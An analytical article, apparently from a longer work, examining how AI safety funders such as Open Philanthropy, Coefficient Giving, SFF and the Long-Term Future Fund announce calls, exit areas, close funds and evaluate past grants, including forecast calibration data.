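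Open Philanthropy extended the deadlines as the call went on. An earlier version, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), set a deadline of 15 April for applications. Open Philanthropy later kept the form open until 15 July, mainly for people it had asked to revise their first submission, and accepted full proposals into August and September. It warned that late submissions would face a high bar and that the bar for proposals would rise as staff moved to other work. Two equally good projects could therefore have received different answers because one arrived in March and the other in August.

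### Linking grants to a call

The 2025 call states a preference, but the public grant list in mid-2025 was little help in checking whether the money followed it, because the list had no field for the call an applicant had answered. The $775,000 grant to Berkeley's InterACT Lab is within the call's usual range, so it might have come from the call. The $28.7 million that FAR.AI received in September 2025 is almost six times the top of that range, so it probably did not. The list entries do not confirm either inference.

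At the stated sizes, the planned $40 million could pay for eight large grants or 800 small ones, so the budget gives little indication of how the money would be divided. It equals about 11 per cent of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Even a complete list of the resulting grants would show how Open Philanthropy applied its stated preferences to only that share of the money.

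A funder may also change its plans after people have applied. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call. It said it would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to support fewer projects than originally announced.

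Coefficient Giving has since published a call that is easier to check. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) for Launchpad Funds, released in September, is for new or growing funds in global health and wellbeing. The funder expects to make at least ten grants of $200,000 to $10 million and at least three of $10 million or more, which would total at least $32 million. Readers will be able to check this forecast by counting the grants, if they can identify them.

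### The governance call and the move towards invited grants

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance took the opposite approach to numbers. The funder set neither a minimum nor a maximum number of grants and intended to support whatever seemed promising enough to clear its bar. It listed six subject areas:

- technical AI governance, which includes ways to make rules enforceable
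- government policy
- the policies of leading AI companies
- international governance
- law
- strategic analysis, including the study of possible threats and of how soon they might arrive

It excluded governance work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI.

Coefficient Giving published fuller selection criteria for this call than for the technical one. At the first stage, it concentrated on whether a project had a plausible way to reduce catastrophic risk, what the applicant had achieved before, and how well the applicant made decisions under uncertainty. Later it also considered the budget and whether applicants had identified the main ways their project could fail or do harm. It usually preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years and consider a renewal once it had evidence of success. Larchfield, at $180,000 a year, was slightly below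 this range. Coefficient Giving thought other funders should ideally support projects of that size, but it let people apply if those funders had turned them down.

Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep the form open indefinitely, but it closed the call on 25 January 2026, explaining that its staff would spend more of their time "proactively identifying and addressing gaps". It said it was excited about the applications it had funded, expected its governance giving to keep growing, and would probably issue more such calls at some point.

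The head of its AI governance and policy team had given a fuller reason eight weeks earlier in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that most activities that would help had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders did not receive promising applications. He contrasted "passive grantmaking", which means assessing renewals and incoming applications, with "active grantmaking", in which staff identify a missing project, search for a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money and build it. He thought active grantmaking had worked very well, but it takes far more staff time, and he was advertising for a recruiter to help.

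If good applications really were that scarce, closing the form did less harm than it might seem. But people the staff have never heard of lose a route to funding that did not depend on someone finding them, and other researchers no longer have current criteria for judging the grants. The funder can assess an applicant's idea from outside, but when it scopes the project and recruits the founder itself, its staff have a stake in the idea before anyone evaluates it. A public explanation of each new organisation would be the most useful substitute for the lost call, but the funder has moved towards shorter entries over the same period.

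Some of the loss is avoidable. In the same post, lukeprog named seven gaps, including better tracking of AI incidents and technology to verify international treaties. He gave each only a line, with no budget or criteria, but a would-be founder could still learn what the funder wanted.

The lack of an explanation is more noticeable when a grant is approved quickly. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. The grant was to set up an institute encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving mentioned it to show how quickly it now decides, but did not say who had approached whom or whether it had considered anyone else for the job.

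### Project Tailwind

Eight months after closing the governance form, Coefficient Giving was running an open call again, this time for people to start organisations. *Project Tailwind* describes a "public call" for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. The funder is also looking for founders privately by employing talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals, contacting people directly and holding pitch days with partner organisations. Anyone can submit an idea, but a founder whom a scout has recommended may well have an advantage.

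Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three levels of funding. Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million pay for 9 to 18 months of developing an idea and building a team. Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million cover 18 to 36 months. The largest grants start at $20 million and may exceed $200 million. The table compares these terms with those of the two earlier calls.

| | Technical research, 2025 | AI governance, closed in 2026 | Project Tailwind, 2026 |
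|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | About $40 million, possibly much more | None stated | None in the FAQ |
| Size of grant | Typically $50,000 to $5 million | Usually $200,000 to $2 million a year at first | $200,000 to over $200 million |
| New organisations | Eligible, with a higher bar | Discouraged if their aims were broad | The main purpose, though existing groups can pitch new teams |
| Reply to a first submission | Expected within two weeks | Planned for everyone, usually within three weeks | Not promised |

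The third row shows the clearest change. In the earlier calls, Coefficient Giving was cautious about new organisations, and in 2026 it went looking for them. The calls serve different purposes, so comparing them may exaggerate how much its views changed. But it has said elsewhere that it now considers creating missing organisations part of its job.

Tailwind is less open at the submission stage. Software removes entries that don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI or that appear to be AI-generated. People who get no reply can't tell whether a grantmaker rejected their idea or the software removed it by mistake.

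According to Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*, a grantmaker has endorsed each idea on the funder's list and wants to fund a solution. The funder would also support many projects that aren't on the list, and existing teams may already be working on some of the listed problems. An outsider can therefore assume that at least one grantmaker wants more work on a listed idea, though an idea's absence is very weak evidence that nobody at Coefficient Giving wants it.

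### SFF's themed rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) nearest equivalent to an RFP is a themed round, which has its own subject, its own recommenders and, when it ends, its own funding total. This makes it much easier to match money to a particular call. In 2024 SFF ran a round on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a kind of hardware that could help enforce rules on AI. Applicants had to propose ways to bring the technology closer to practical use. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives an estimate of $1 million to $4 million before the round and an expected total of $4.1 million after it.

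This is a good match, and the separate results let readers see which grants belong to the call. The estimate was easy to meet, though, since its top was four times its bottom. Readers cannot tell why the total ended just above the range. The proposals may have been better than Tallinn expected, or he may have been willing to spend more. The main round that year exceeded its estimate by far more, totaling $19.86 million against a maximum estimate of $15 million.

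For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced themed rounds on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment, each with an estimated $2 million to $4 million. The organisers called AI's present effect on the environment tiny but thought it could become much greater, and they chose carbon emissions as a focus partly because they are relatively easy to measure. They argued that how people treat animals now may shape how AI systems treat all sentient life. They hoped that enhancing human intelligence would let people keep pace with AI.

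The organisers wanted to diversify what SFF funds, so they chose three themes that may not have found support in earlier rounds. The themes are therefore not necessarily Tallinn's main concerns. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026), a recommender in the 2026 main round, puts the risk of human extinction from AI first among Tallinn's priorities. Under that heading he lists restrictive measures, such as speed limits on training and a global off switch, and constructive ones, such as safety guarantees that people can read and check. Extinction risk has no themed round, but the Main Track, with an estimated $10 million to $20 million, already covers it.

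Grants may also match their round's theme less closely in 2026 than they did in the hardware round. The Speculators who approve early grants can move an application into a themed round even if the applicant did not ask for it, so the final totals may include projects whose founders were not responding to that call.

### Scarce applicants and missing topics

SFF's themes show that a funder may announce a topic because it has supported too little of it before. Coefficient Giving's governance call is similar. It listed a database of AI incidents and better cybersecurity for model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, as examples of suitable work. In December 2025, while the call was still open, lukeprog named incident tracking and AI security among the remaining gaps. He added that some of the gaps saw a little activity, but not nearly enough. Evidently the call had not produced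 the projects the funder wanted, and these topics were not yet well funded.

A funder's grants can look like the reverse of its preferences when few people apply in the areas it most wants to fund. Suppose a funder stars tests for deception in its request for proposals and leaves benchmarks unmarked. It funds three of six applications for the tests and 12 of 150 for benchmarks. The grant list would show four times as many benchmark grants, although applicants in the starred area were about six times as likely to succeed. Without the application numbers, an outsider could easily conclude that the funder had ignored its own call.

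The supply of good applicants also changes over time. Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applications as an SFF recommender in 2021, but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025. SFF's total for his 2021 round was still near the middle of its estimate, so comparing the two would not have revealed the shortage he describes.

Topics can be missing from a call for the opposite reason, because the funder already has people working on them. In the governance call, Coefficient Giving recommended that past recipients contact their grant investigator directly, and it has encouraged some of them to bring it larger plans. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, received a $68 million renewal over three years in this way, more than double the funder's support over the previous four. The governance call's six areas included strategic analysis, which covered forecasting when powerful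 AI might arrive. Coefficient Giving was about to spend far more on such work when the call closed in January 2026, although someone who saw it close might have thought the funder was losing interest.

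## Notices that a funder is leaving an area or closing

A missing renewal can mislead readers as easily as a closed call for proposals can. Suppose Larchfield Lab, which received $180,000 in March 2024, never appears in the funder's database again. Its test may have failed. The funder may have dropped the whole subject, had less money, or raised its standard for everybody. Or Larchfield may have found a better offer and never asked for more. The database looks the same in every case, but only a failed test should make another donor doubt the lab.

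An exit notice can rule some of these explanations out. A complete one would contain:

- the area, described precisely enough for applicants to tell whether their project falls inside it
- the reason, and above all whether the funder had come to doubt the work
- the date after which the funder will make no new commitments
- the final grants, so that readers don't mistake them for ordinary ones
- the effect on current grantees, including any renewals they were expecting

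A grant listing occasionally gives partial notice that a funder is leaving. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* records $2.96 million over two years for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit Habryka leads. Most of the money was for LessWrong, Lightcone's forum on reasoning and AI, and for exploring new projects. Open Philanthropy labelled the other $370,000 an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work, so readers could tell that this work would probably get no more funding, but not why. Habryka later wrote that the decision came out of the blue, after six months of delays.

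### The 2024 Good Ventures exits

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" within the broader areas it supported through Open Philanthropy. It did not name them. They made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one area, and it was not ending any whole programme. By default, it would also not enter new causes in the near term.

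Good Ventures said it had expanded quickly and taken on too much. Each new cause took its leaders' time and energy, and they wanted to support fewer strategies, ones they felt more "bought in" to. It had already told the affected grantees, apologised to them, and stressed that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It also took responsibility for the decision and said Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it.

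The exits sound small as percentages, but 5 per cent of Good Ventures' giving could be most of the money in several small fields. Habryka later put its giving on Open Philanthropy's recommendation at about $600 million a year, so 5 per cent would be up to $30 million. An organisation in one of those fields could tell little from the percentages about how much money its field was losing.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum the same month. Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* apologised for the surprise and for not having anticipated it better. His only example of work that Good Ventures would not fund was research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which he described as a possible new area that his staff had wanted to explore. Readers therefore still had no official example of an existing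 area that Good Ventures was leaving.

Berger also said that his staff would face a higher bar for any grant that drew on Good Ventures' limited attention. Habryka argued in the comments that they would now be unable to make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants, and called the shift "huge". Berger accepted "non-trivial" but said "huge" was a judgement call. From mid-2024, an organisation might therefore be missing from the grant database because Open Philanthropy's staff did not recommend it to Good Ventures, even though they thought highly of it.

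#### What Moskovitz added

Moskovitz answered questions at some length in the comments on Berger's post. Many readers thought he was worried about his reputation, but he objected that "PR risk" was too narrow a description. He also had limited energy, attention and political influence, which he found scarcer than money. The cuts were in areas where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high.

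He gave insect welfare as an example of low conviction. He had thought about it for a long time and could imagine being persuaded, but he was not yet convinced that it should get money that could help chickens, cows or pigs. He preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it lead. He also no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, the network of people around LessWrong who try to improve their reasoning, even if supporting it seemed beneficial on balance. He could not get to know every grantee, so he had decided to make cuts in "broad strokes".

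One commenter suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent organisation and let it choose the unusual grants. Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself, and that his team had correctly told him that critics would still hold him responsible. In 2019 Good Ventures had made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but people in the city still blamed him and Tuna, and a public clarification helped only slightly.

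The example better explains why he might want to leave an area than why he would not name it. He had a separate reason for not naming it: he thought people would use any further detail to attack the decision. He later clarified that he meant effective altruists, who would want to argue about exactly where the limits lay. "So I'll choose to be less legible instead," he wrote, in a comment later quoted in the discussion beneath *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast interview with Habryka.

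These comments are the fullest account of the decision, but a later reader could easily miss that Moskovitz wrote them, because he deleted his forum account and they now appear as anonymous. Some of the other anonymous comments are not his, according to the notes to *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, another page for the same podcast. The hosts had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, and it sent a written response.

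#### What grantees and others identified

There was no official list of the areas the funder was leaving, so people compiled their own. One commenter on Berger's post listed wild animal welfare, the welfare of all invertebrates (including farmed shrimp), digital minds and gene editing, and another reader asked for the source.

A few months later, in the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding*, someone from the research group Rethink Priorities reported that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Good Ventures had supported much of the group's work over the previous 18 months. The Navigation Fund had promised to sustain the insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding. The writer also thought the group had lost significant funding for research on digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative.

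Habryka reported the broadest exclusion on the AI side. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding* quotes his appeal for donations, which says that Good Ventures would not accept any recommendation to fund Lightcone. It would also refuse projects that did almost any "rationality community building", even as a small part of their work, though Habryka found the exact limits unclear. He is a good source on Lightcone's loss of funding because he knew what Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone, but a weaker one on the general rule, which he had to infer. He was also asking readers for money to replace the lost funding.

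The dispute over conservative AI policy work shows how hard such inferences are to check. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund anything even slightly right of centre, and one person replied only, "This is false." Others looked for counterexamples and found a Norwegian think tank, which is weak evidence about American politics, and a 2021 grant to the American Conservative Union's criminal justice centre, which predates the change. Someone gave a language model the list of 2024 grants and asked it to find politically coded ones. None of this could establish how Good Ventures would treat the next application.

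lukeprog (2024), of Open Philanthropy, partly settled the question in November 2024. He wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that his organisation's decision not to fund someone "says nothing about why", and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. He added that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre work to several funders. When a commenter called Jason asked whether it meant anything that this sentence left out Good Ventures, lukeprog confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the limits were fuzzy but much narrower than Habryka had claimed. Another reader asked which kinds he meant and got no reply.

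#### For and against naming the areas

Good Ventures had some good reasons for discretion. It had told the people who were losing funding, and it owed no public account of a private donation. If it had named an area, other donors might have taken this as a judgement on the work, however it explained the decision. A precise boundary would also have invited people with a strong financial interest to argue about every project close to it.

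But leaving out the list did not prevent the argument, since Berger's post drew more than 140 comments. A list might have drawn even more, though commenters would at least have been debating the decision rather than trying to work out what it was.

Jason made the best case for disclosure in lukeprog's thread. He was worried about people planning their careers in a field where one funder supplies much of the money. Someone who cares about a niche that this funder has stopped supporting might do more good by earning money and donating it than by working in the niche, but they can only make that choice if they know the funding has stopped. He did not criticise a donor for declining to support work that conflicts with its values. In the earlier discussion, a commenter had compared the exits to mass layoffs, for which American law requires longer notice because many people will be looking for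 similar jobs at once. Grantees who lose the same funder are in a similar position.

lukeprog replied that, for conservative AI policy, the disclosure should not change what people did. Other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, perhaps tens of millions, and his team had found few opportunities good enough to use it. In the past year it had helped to direct tens of millions from funders other than Good Ventures to work on catastrophic risks, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had left. Habryka thought that the team simply did not meet most of the people who could do the work well. If lukeprog was right, a public list would have done little harm in this area and might have brought in applicants. His argument also does not help the researchers on invertebrates, who did report a shortage of money.

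Jason's argument requires only that Good Ventures name the areas, which it could have done without defending the choice, much as funders exclude topics from a call for proposals without arguing against them. Moskovitz may be right that people would have demanded a defence anyway, but he had to deal with that demand whether or not Good Ventures named the areas.

On 1 October 2025, Berger commented beneath his old post that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and a few smaller areas such as macrostrategy (the study of what most affects humanity's long-term prospects), case by case. He had not previously linked macrostrategy to the restrictions, so readers learned of that limit only as it was easing. He did not mention invertebrates or wild animals. A researcher who had given up on the field in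 2024 had no particular reason to check the old post, and twelve days later somebody reposted the comment because they thought people had missed it.

### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

The notices of the LTFF's closure in 2026 made clear what was ending. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, on the fund's page, says that the fund no longer takes applications or donations and directs visitors to the Transformative AI Fund. It also says that EA Funds chose to close the fund. In the longer notice on the forum, one of the managers explained that they had decided to step back, and that closing the fund seemed right because donors had trusted them in particular. Both accounts can be true, but they give different impressions of who made the decision.

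The manager gave the reasons in his own name and warned that his colleagues might disagree. When the fund started in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026, other funders had large programmes for technical research, policy, fieldbuilding and people changing careers. The managers also had other work they thought did more good, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

He also questioned the common view that the field needed more hours of evaluation to handle the billions of dollars expected from the employees of AI companies. He thought it had a greater need for people who notice important considerations that others underrate, and he doubted that full-time grantmakers were well placed to develop such insights. This was the argument for the LTFF's part-time managers. However, the part-time model did not suit most of what the LTFF did. The fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism,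 gains a lot from dedicated staff who can work through many small applications and coordinate with its operations teams.

Legal and reputational constraints made this worse. Most of the fund's grants were well within what the charity could do, but a meaningful share of those he was most excited about were not, because they went to individuals or companies, or supported work close to policy and advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time. He thought the charity's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working within it.

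He called this a matter of preference, not a problem the new fund inherits. That seems a little optimistic, since the Transformative AI Fund belongs to the same charity and may make the same kinds of grant. He added that the charity was working on better procedures for such grants. If it succeeds, the new fund will handle difficult grants more easily than the old one did, but donors would need to see some of them to know.

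The managers also retired the fund's name, because its track record reflected their own judgement. Under a new name, donors and applicants would have to judge Lowe Lundin, who leads the Transformative AI Fund, on his own record. This was unusually considerate towards donors, because keeping the familiar name would probably have made it easier to raise money.

#### Where the remaining money goes

The LTFF's managers will direct up to three-quarters of the balance, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Lundin can make recommendations, but the managers will make the final decisions. The other quarter will fund the Transformative AI Fund's first independent grants, so that it can start before it has raised money and built a track record.

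This gives the old managers up to $2.8 million of the balance of about $3.7 million, and the new fund about $0.9 million. Habryka expects only about $2 million from the LTFF in the first round, so some of the managers' share may go elsewhere, or the fund may have had other commitments. Lightcone waived its fees of 5 per cent, which would have been $100,000 on $2 million.

The managers justified the division by what donors had intended. People gave to the LTFF because they trusted its managers, who will still allocate most of the money. This reasoning is weaker for the remaining quarter of the money, which goes to a fund with a different leader and a narrower scope. The LTFF could support any work to improve the long-term future, while the new fund concentrates on AI. According to the notice, the LTFF had mostly supported AI work in recent years anyway, but this might not reassure someone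 who gave because of its biosecurity grants.

Applicants received more practical help. The managers moved almost all LTFF applications into Lightcone Commons, if the applicants had agreed to share them. The new fund has an open call with rolling decisions, so people without connections can still apply for small grants at any time. The notice offers much less to people whose LTFF grants were still running, and it does not replace the payout reports missing since 2024.

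### A higher bar after FTX

A funder can also stop supporting projects without leaving any area, by raising the standard for all of them. Open Philanthropy did this after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The FTX Foundation had quickly become a major funder of longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future and includes much of AI safety. Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX, so the collapse did not shrink its budget, but many organisations that had relied on the foundation would now need another funder.

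That month, Karnofsky explained that Open Philanthropy would have to support a smaller proportion of applicants because more were seeking its money. It would turn down some grants that it would previously have made, and make others smaller. In the meantime, it paused most new longtermist commitments.

Open Philanthropy also invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, it limited the offer to work on biosecurity, AI risk and building the longtermist part of the effective altruism community. It promised to judge them by the same standard as other applicants, but warned that this standard would probably rise.

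A follow-up post, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, describes how the staff set the new bar. They ranked grants and divided them into tiers, with the best in tier 1. They estimated an annual budget on the cautious assumption that longtermist work would receive 30 to 50 per cent of all Open Philanthropy's available money. Then they compared the cost of funding everything down to tier 2, tier 3 and so on. They agreed, with "a heavy dose of intuition", to fund the top four tiers and some of the fifth.

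Suppose each tier costs $20 million a year and the budget is $90 million, which pays for the first four tiers and half of the fifth. If Larchfield is in the other half, it loses its funding even though neither its work nor the funder's opinion of it has changed. It would regain its funding if the budget rose to $100 million. Such an increase was a real possibility at Open Philanthropy, which was reconsidering how to divide its money and thought that longtermist work might end up with more than half.

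Applicants can use such an explanation even though it doesn't name those who lost out. They know that the funder still wants work in their area, so a stronger proposal might succeed, whereas an organisation that studies shrimp welfare could not have regained Good Ventures' funding by improving its budget. But outsiders can't tell from a tier number how strong a proposal has to be unless they know which grants the tier contains. Bergal gave a figure for the LTFF that is easier to interpret, estimating that the higher bar it adopted at the end of 2022 would have excluded 28 per cent of its grants from earlier that year.

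### The three notices compared

| Part of a complete notice | Good Ventures, 2024 | LTFF, 2026 | Open Philanthropy's higher bar, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Not in the official statement. Staff confirmed some limits later, in comments | Clear, since the whole fund closed | Clear, since the bar applied to all longtermist grants |
| Reason | Given for the exits in general. Moskovitz discussed a few areas in comments | Given in detail by one manager | Given, with the method for setting the bar |
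| Date | Announced in June 2024, with no public end date for each area | Closed to applications and donations in 2026 | Pause from November 2022, until the new bar replaced it |
| Final grants | Not identified | Not listed, though the managers explained how they would divide the balance | Not applicable, because grantmaking continued |
| Effect on current grantees | Good Ventures told them privately | Explained for applicants, but hardly for existing grantees | Renewals faced a higher bar. Former FTX grantees could apply |

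Open Philanthropy's decision was the easiest to explain, because a general shortage of money is unlikely to offend anyone and the collapse of FTX was already public. The LTFF's managers were giving up their own roles, so they had little to lose by being open. Good Ventures disclosed the least. It had to tell people in particular fields that it no longer wanted to support their work, while it continued to fund related ones.

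Neither of the two funders that left identified its final grants, although doing so would have required very little explanation. Good Ventures knew which grants it did not intend to renew. If Open Philanthropy had marked them in its database, as it did with Lightcone's $370,000 grant in 2023, other donors could have found the organisations that would soon need money, without Moskovitz having to defend a list of areas.

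## Retrospectives: the few published looks back

Even if a funder labels a grant as its last, other donors can't tell whether the project worked. The three funders have seldom published checks on whether projects worked, and much of what people call a retrospective is less demanding than such a check.

To check the outcome of the Larchfield Lab grant, someone could find out in 2026 whether any AI company uses the lab's test. Checking the funder's judgement would require collecting hundreds of its forecasts and seeing, for example, whether about half of the events it gave a 50% chance happened. A funder can do well on this even if most of its projects fail, as long as it expected them to. An annual review doesn't test outcomes or judgement in these ways. The funder might mention Larchfield as one of the year's successes, but it chooses its examples after seeing the results and seldom compares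 them with what it had hoped for.

### An outside check on the LTFF's early grants

Sempere (2021), an outsider, carried out the broadest public check on the LTFF's outcomes. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, he looked at 28 grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, by which time the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest, and rated the other 23.

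He briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for information on each grant. He consulted few other people, partly to keep the cost down and partly to see how much he could find out without them. He said he aimed to get 80 per cent of the value in 20 per cent of the time.

| Rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
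| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 per cent, but the table supports other figures. Only 26 per cent of the grants did better than expected, while 48 per cent met or exceeded expectations. The latter figure rises to 65 per cent excluding the six grants with very little information, which received more money than any other group. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found that the recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

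A reader asked Sempere whose expectations he meant. He replied that he judged each grant by whether it had achieved the purpose in the fund's rationale or something similarly valuable. He could do this because the managers had published their reasons, though he still found some of those reasons opaque. For most of the fund's 2022 grants, an evaluator would have only a line in a table.

Sempere published two of his assessments as examples. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, while the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated a cost of about 7 cents per view if the fund gave Miles one grant a year. Miles also had income from supporters, so the fund deserved only part of the credit, but Sempere thought even 30 cents per view would be cheap. He rated the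 grant more successful than expected, but said its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he could not measure.

The other example was a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Matyuhin reported that the money had kept the centre running until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved online, with 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere judged that the grant had been as successful as expected. He relied heavily on Matyuhin's account because he found Kocherga hard to assess without knowing Russian.

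Sempere published only the totals, which readers can't check, and kept the full version, which discusses each grant, private. He thought that most recipients had taken reasonable risks, and that a public verdict of failure could distress them or make others treat them badly. His assessments were also speculative, and a mistake could seriously harm a grantee. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and a few told him it was at least somewhat useful.

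The head of EA Funds welcomed the evaluation and encouraged others to review the funds. In reply to a question about paying for such work, someone from EA Funds suggested $2,000 for any evaluation that received enough votes on the forum, whatever it concluded. The writer worried that payment might encourage evaluators to say what the fund wanted to hear. Someone who had read the private version said few of the results were surprising and regular readers of the two forums could probably have guessed most of them. This may mean that the ratings were accurate. But Sempere's main evidence came from searching the same forums, so the ratings may also partly reflect how visible each recipient was there.

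### What the fund's managers said about their own grants

In 2019 one of the LTFF's managers said he expected to study past grants when the recipients applied again, because the findings would then affect a real decision. Habryka's 2023 reassessment of Alex Turner's research is a good example of such a review. But this approach leaves out people who never apply again, who may include both those whose projects collapsed and those who did so well that a larger funder took over.

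Nicolae (2024) prompted a different kind of reassessment with *Review of Past Grants*. Nicolae complained that EA Funds published payout reports but no reports on outcomes, and searched its grants database for outcomes. The main example was a $100,000 grant from July 2022 to Lone Pine Games for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of designing an AI system that does not resist being switched off.

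The grant's main evaluator said in the comments that they would probably not have made the same grant in 2024, because it had produced nothing of high quality and money had become scarcer. People who defended the decision conceded that it looked bad in retrospect, but pointed out that the fund had made it when FTX's money was plentiful and good projects were hard to find, and that most software start-ups also produce little. Someone from the fund believed that the developer had worked the promised hours. The fund had not paid in stages. For a similar grant, it would now try to tie payments to agreed results, although working these out could double the time an application takes.

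This is a frank account of one failure, but Nicolae had picked the case because it looked odd. The post reported many others, some of them worse, including online creators who had made hardly any content and researchers who had published no papers. Readers can't work out a failure or success rate from examples that a critic or funder selected. The fund's departing chair also selected examples in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, where she named some grants she considered great.

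The fund had the material for a more systematic review, since recipients sent it progress reports every six months, which it used when they applied again. In the discussion under *Review of Past Grants*, one manager wrote that better public retrospectives would be among his top priorities if he had more time. A commenter proposed spending 2 per cent of the money on an outside evaluator, who could cover three years of grants for $60,000 if the fund gave away $1 million a year. At the rate the LTFF was spending in 2022, 2 per cent would have paid for several such reviews. Another suggestion was an automatic form that would show recipients their original application and ask how well they had met its aims, and a person would audit a random sample of the answers.

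Even the existing evidence was not well known. One commenter had concluded in 2022 that EA Funds had raised about $50 million without publishing any assessment of completed grants. The commenter learned of Sempere's evaluation only from this discussion.

### Open Philanthropy's study of its forecasts

Open Philanthropy addressed the question of judgement by recording numerical forecasts about its grants, starting in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. It may therefore have put a number on the "strong chance" of renewal mentioned on that year's MIRI page, but it never published one.

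The grant investigator can include forecasts in the internal writeup, each with a probability and a date. A typical forecast gives a 70 per cent chance that the recipient will have staff in at least two more European countries by a given date. When the grant comes up for renewal, or after the date has passed, the investigator marks the forecast true or false. Software then shows investigators how often their forecasts came true, compared with the probabilities they gave.

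The results come from Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*. They cover all of Open Philanthropy's causes, not only AI.

| Status on 16 March 2022 | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Scored as true | 382 |
| Scored as false | 361 |
| Marked "not assessed" | 115 |
| Due but not yet scored | 487 |
| Not yet due | 1,448 |
| No end date recorded | 57 |
| Total | 2,850 |

The analysis uses the 743 forecasts in the first two rows. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Prieto sorted the forecasts into bands of ten percentage points and found that Open Philanthropy was reasonably well calibrated overall. In the lowest band, for instance, staff gave events an average chance of 6 per cent, and 12 per cent of them happened.

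The clear exception was the top band, where staff were more than 90 per cent confident but the events happened only slightly more than half the time. That band contained eight forecasts, of which presumably five came true. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time would miss three or more out of eight only about 4 per cent of the time, so the evidence of overconfidence is stronger than the small sample suggests, although it gives little idea of how overconfident staff were. When Prieto later pooled all the forecasts into two groups, above and below 50 per cent, he found only weak evidence that staff were overconfident in general.

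#### Accuracy

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. About half the events that Open Philanthropy's staff forecast did happen, so someone who answered "50 per cent" every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts would have been useless. Prieto therefore also reported the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the funder gives a 70 per cent chance that an AI company will adopt Larchfield's test. The forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if one does, and (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49, if none does. A constant forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

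Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217. One can split this into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

0.217 = 0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004

Uncertainty depends on how often the events happen, and 0.250 is its maximum. Miscalibration was tiny. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, and here it could have ranged from 0 to 0.25. A funder would get the same 0.037 if it sorted its forecasts into two equal groups and 69 per cent of one group and 31 per cent of the other came true. That shows a real but modest ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored about 0.21 on their own questions.

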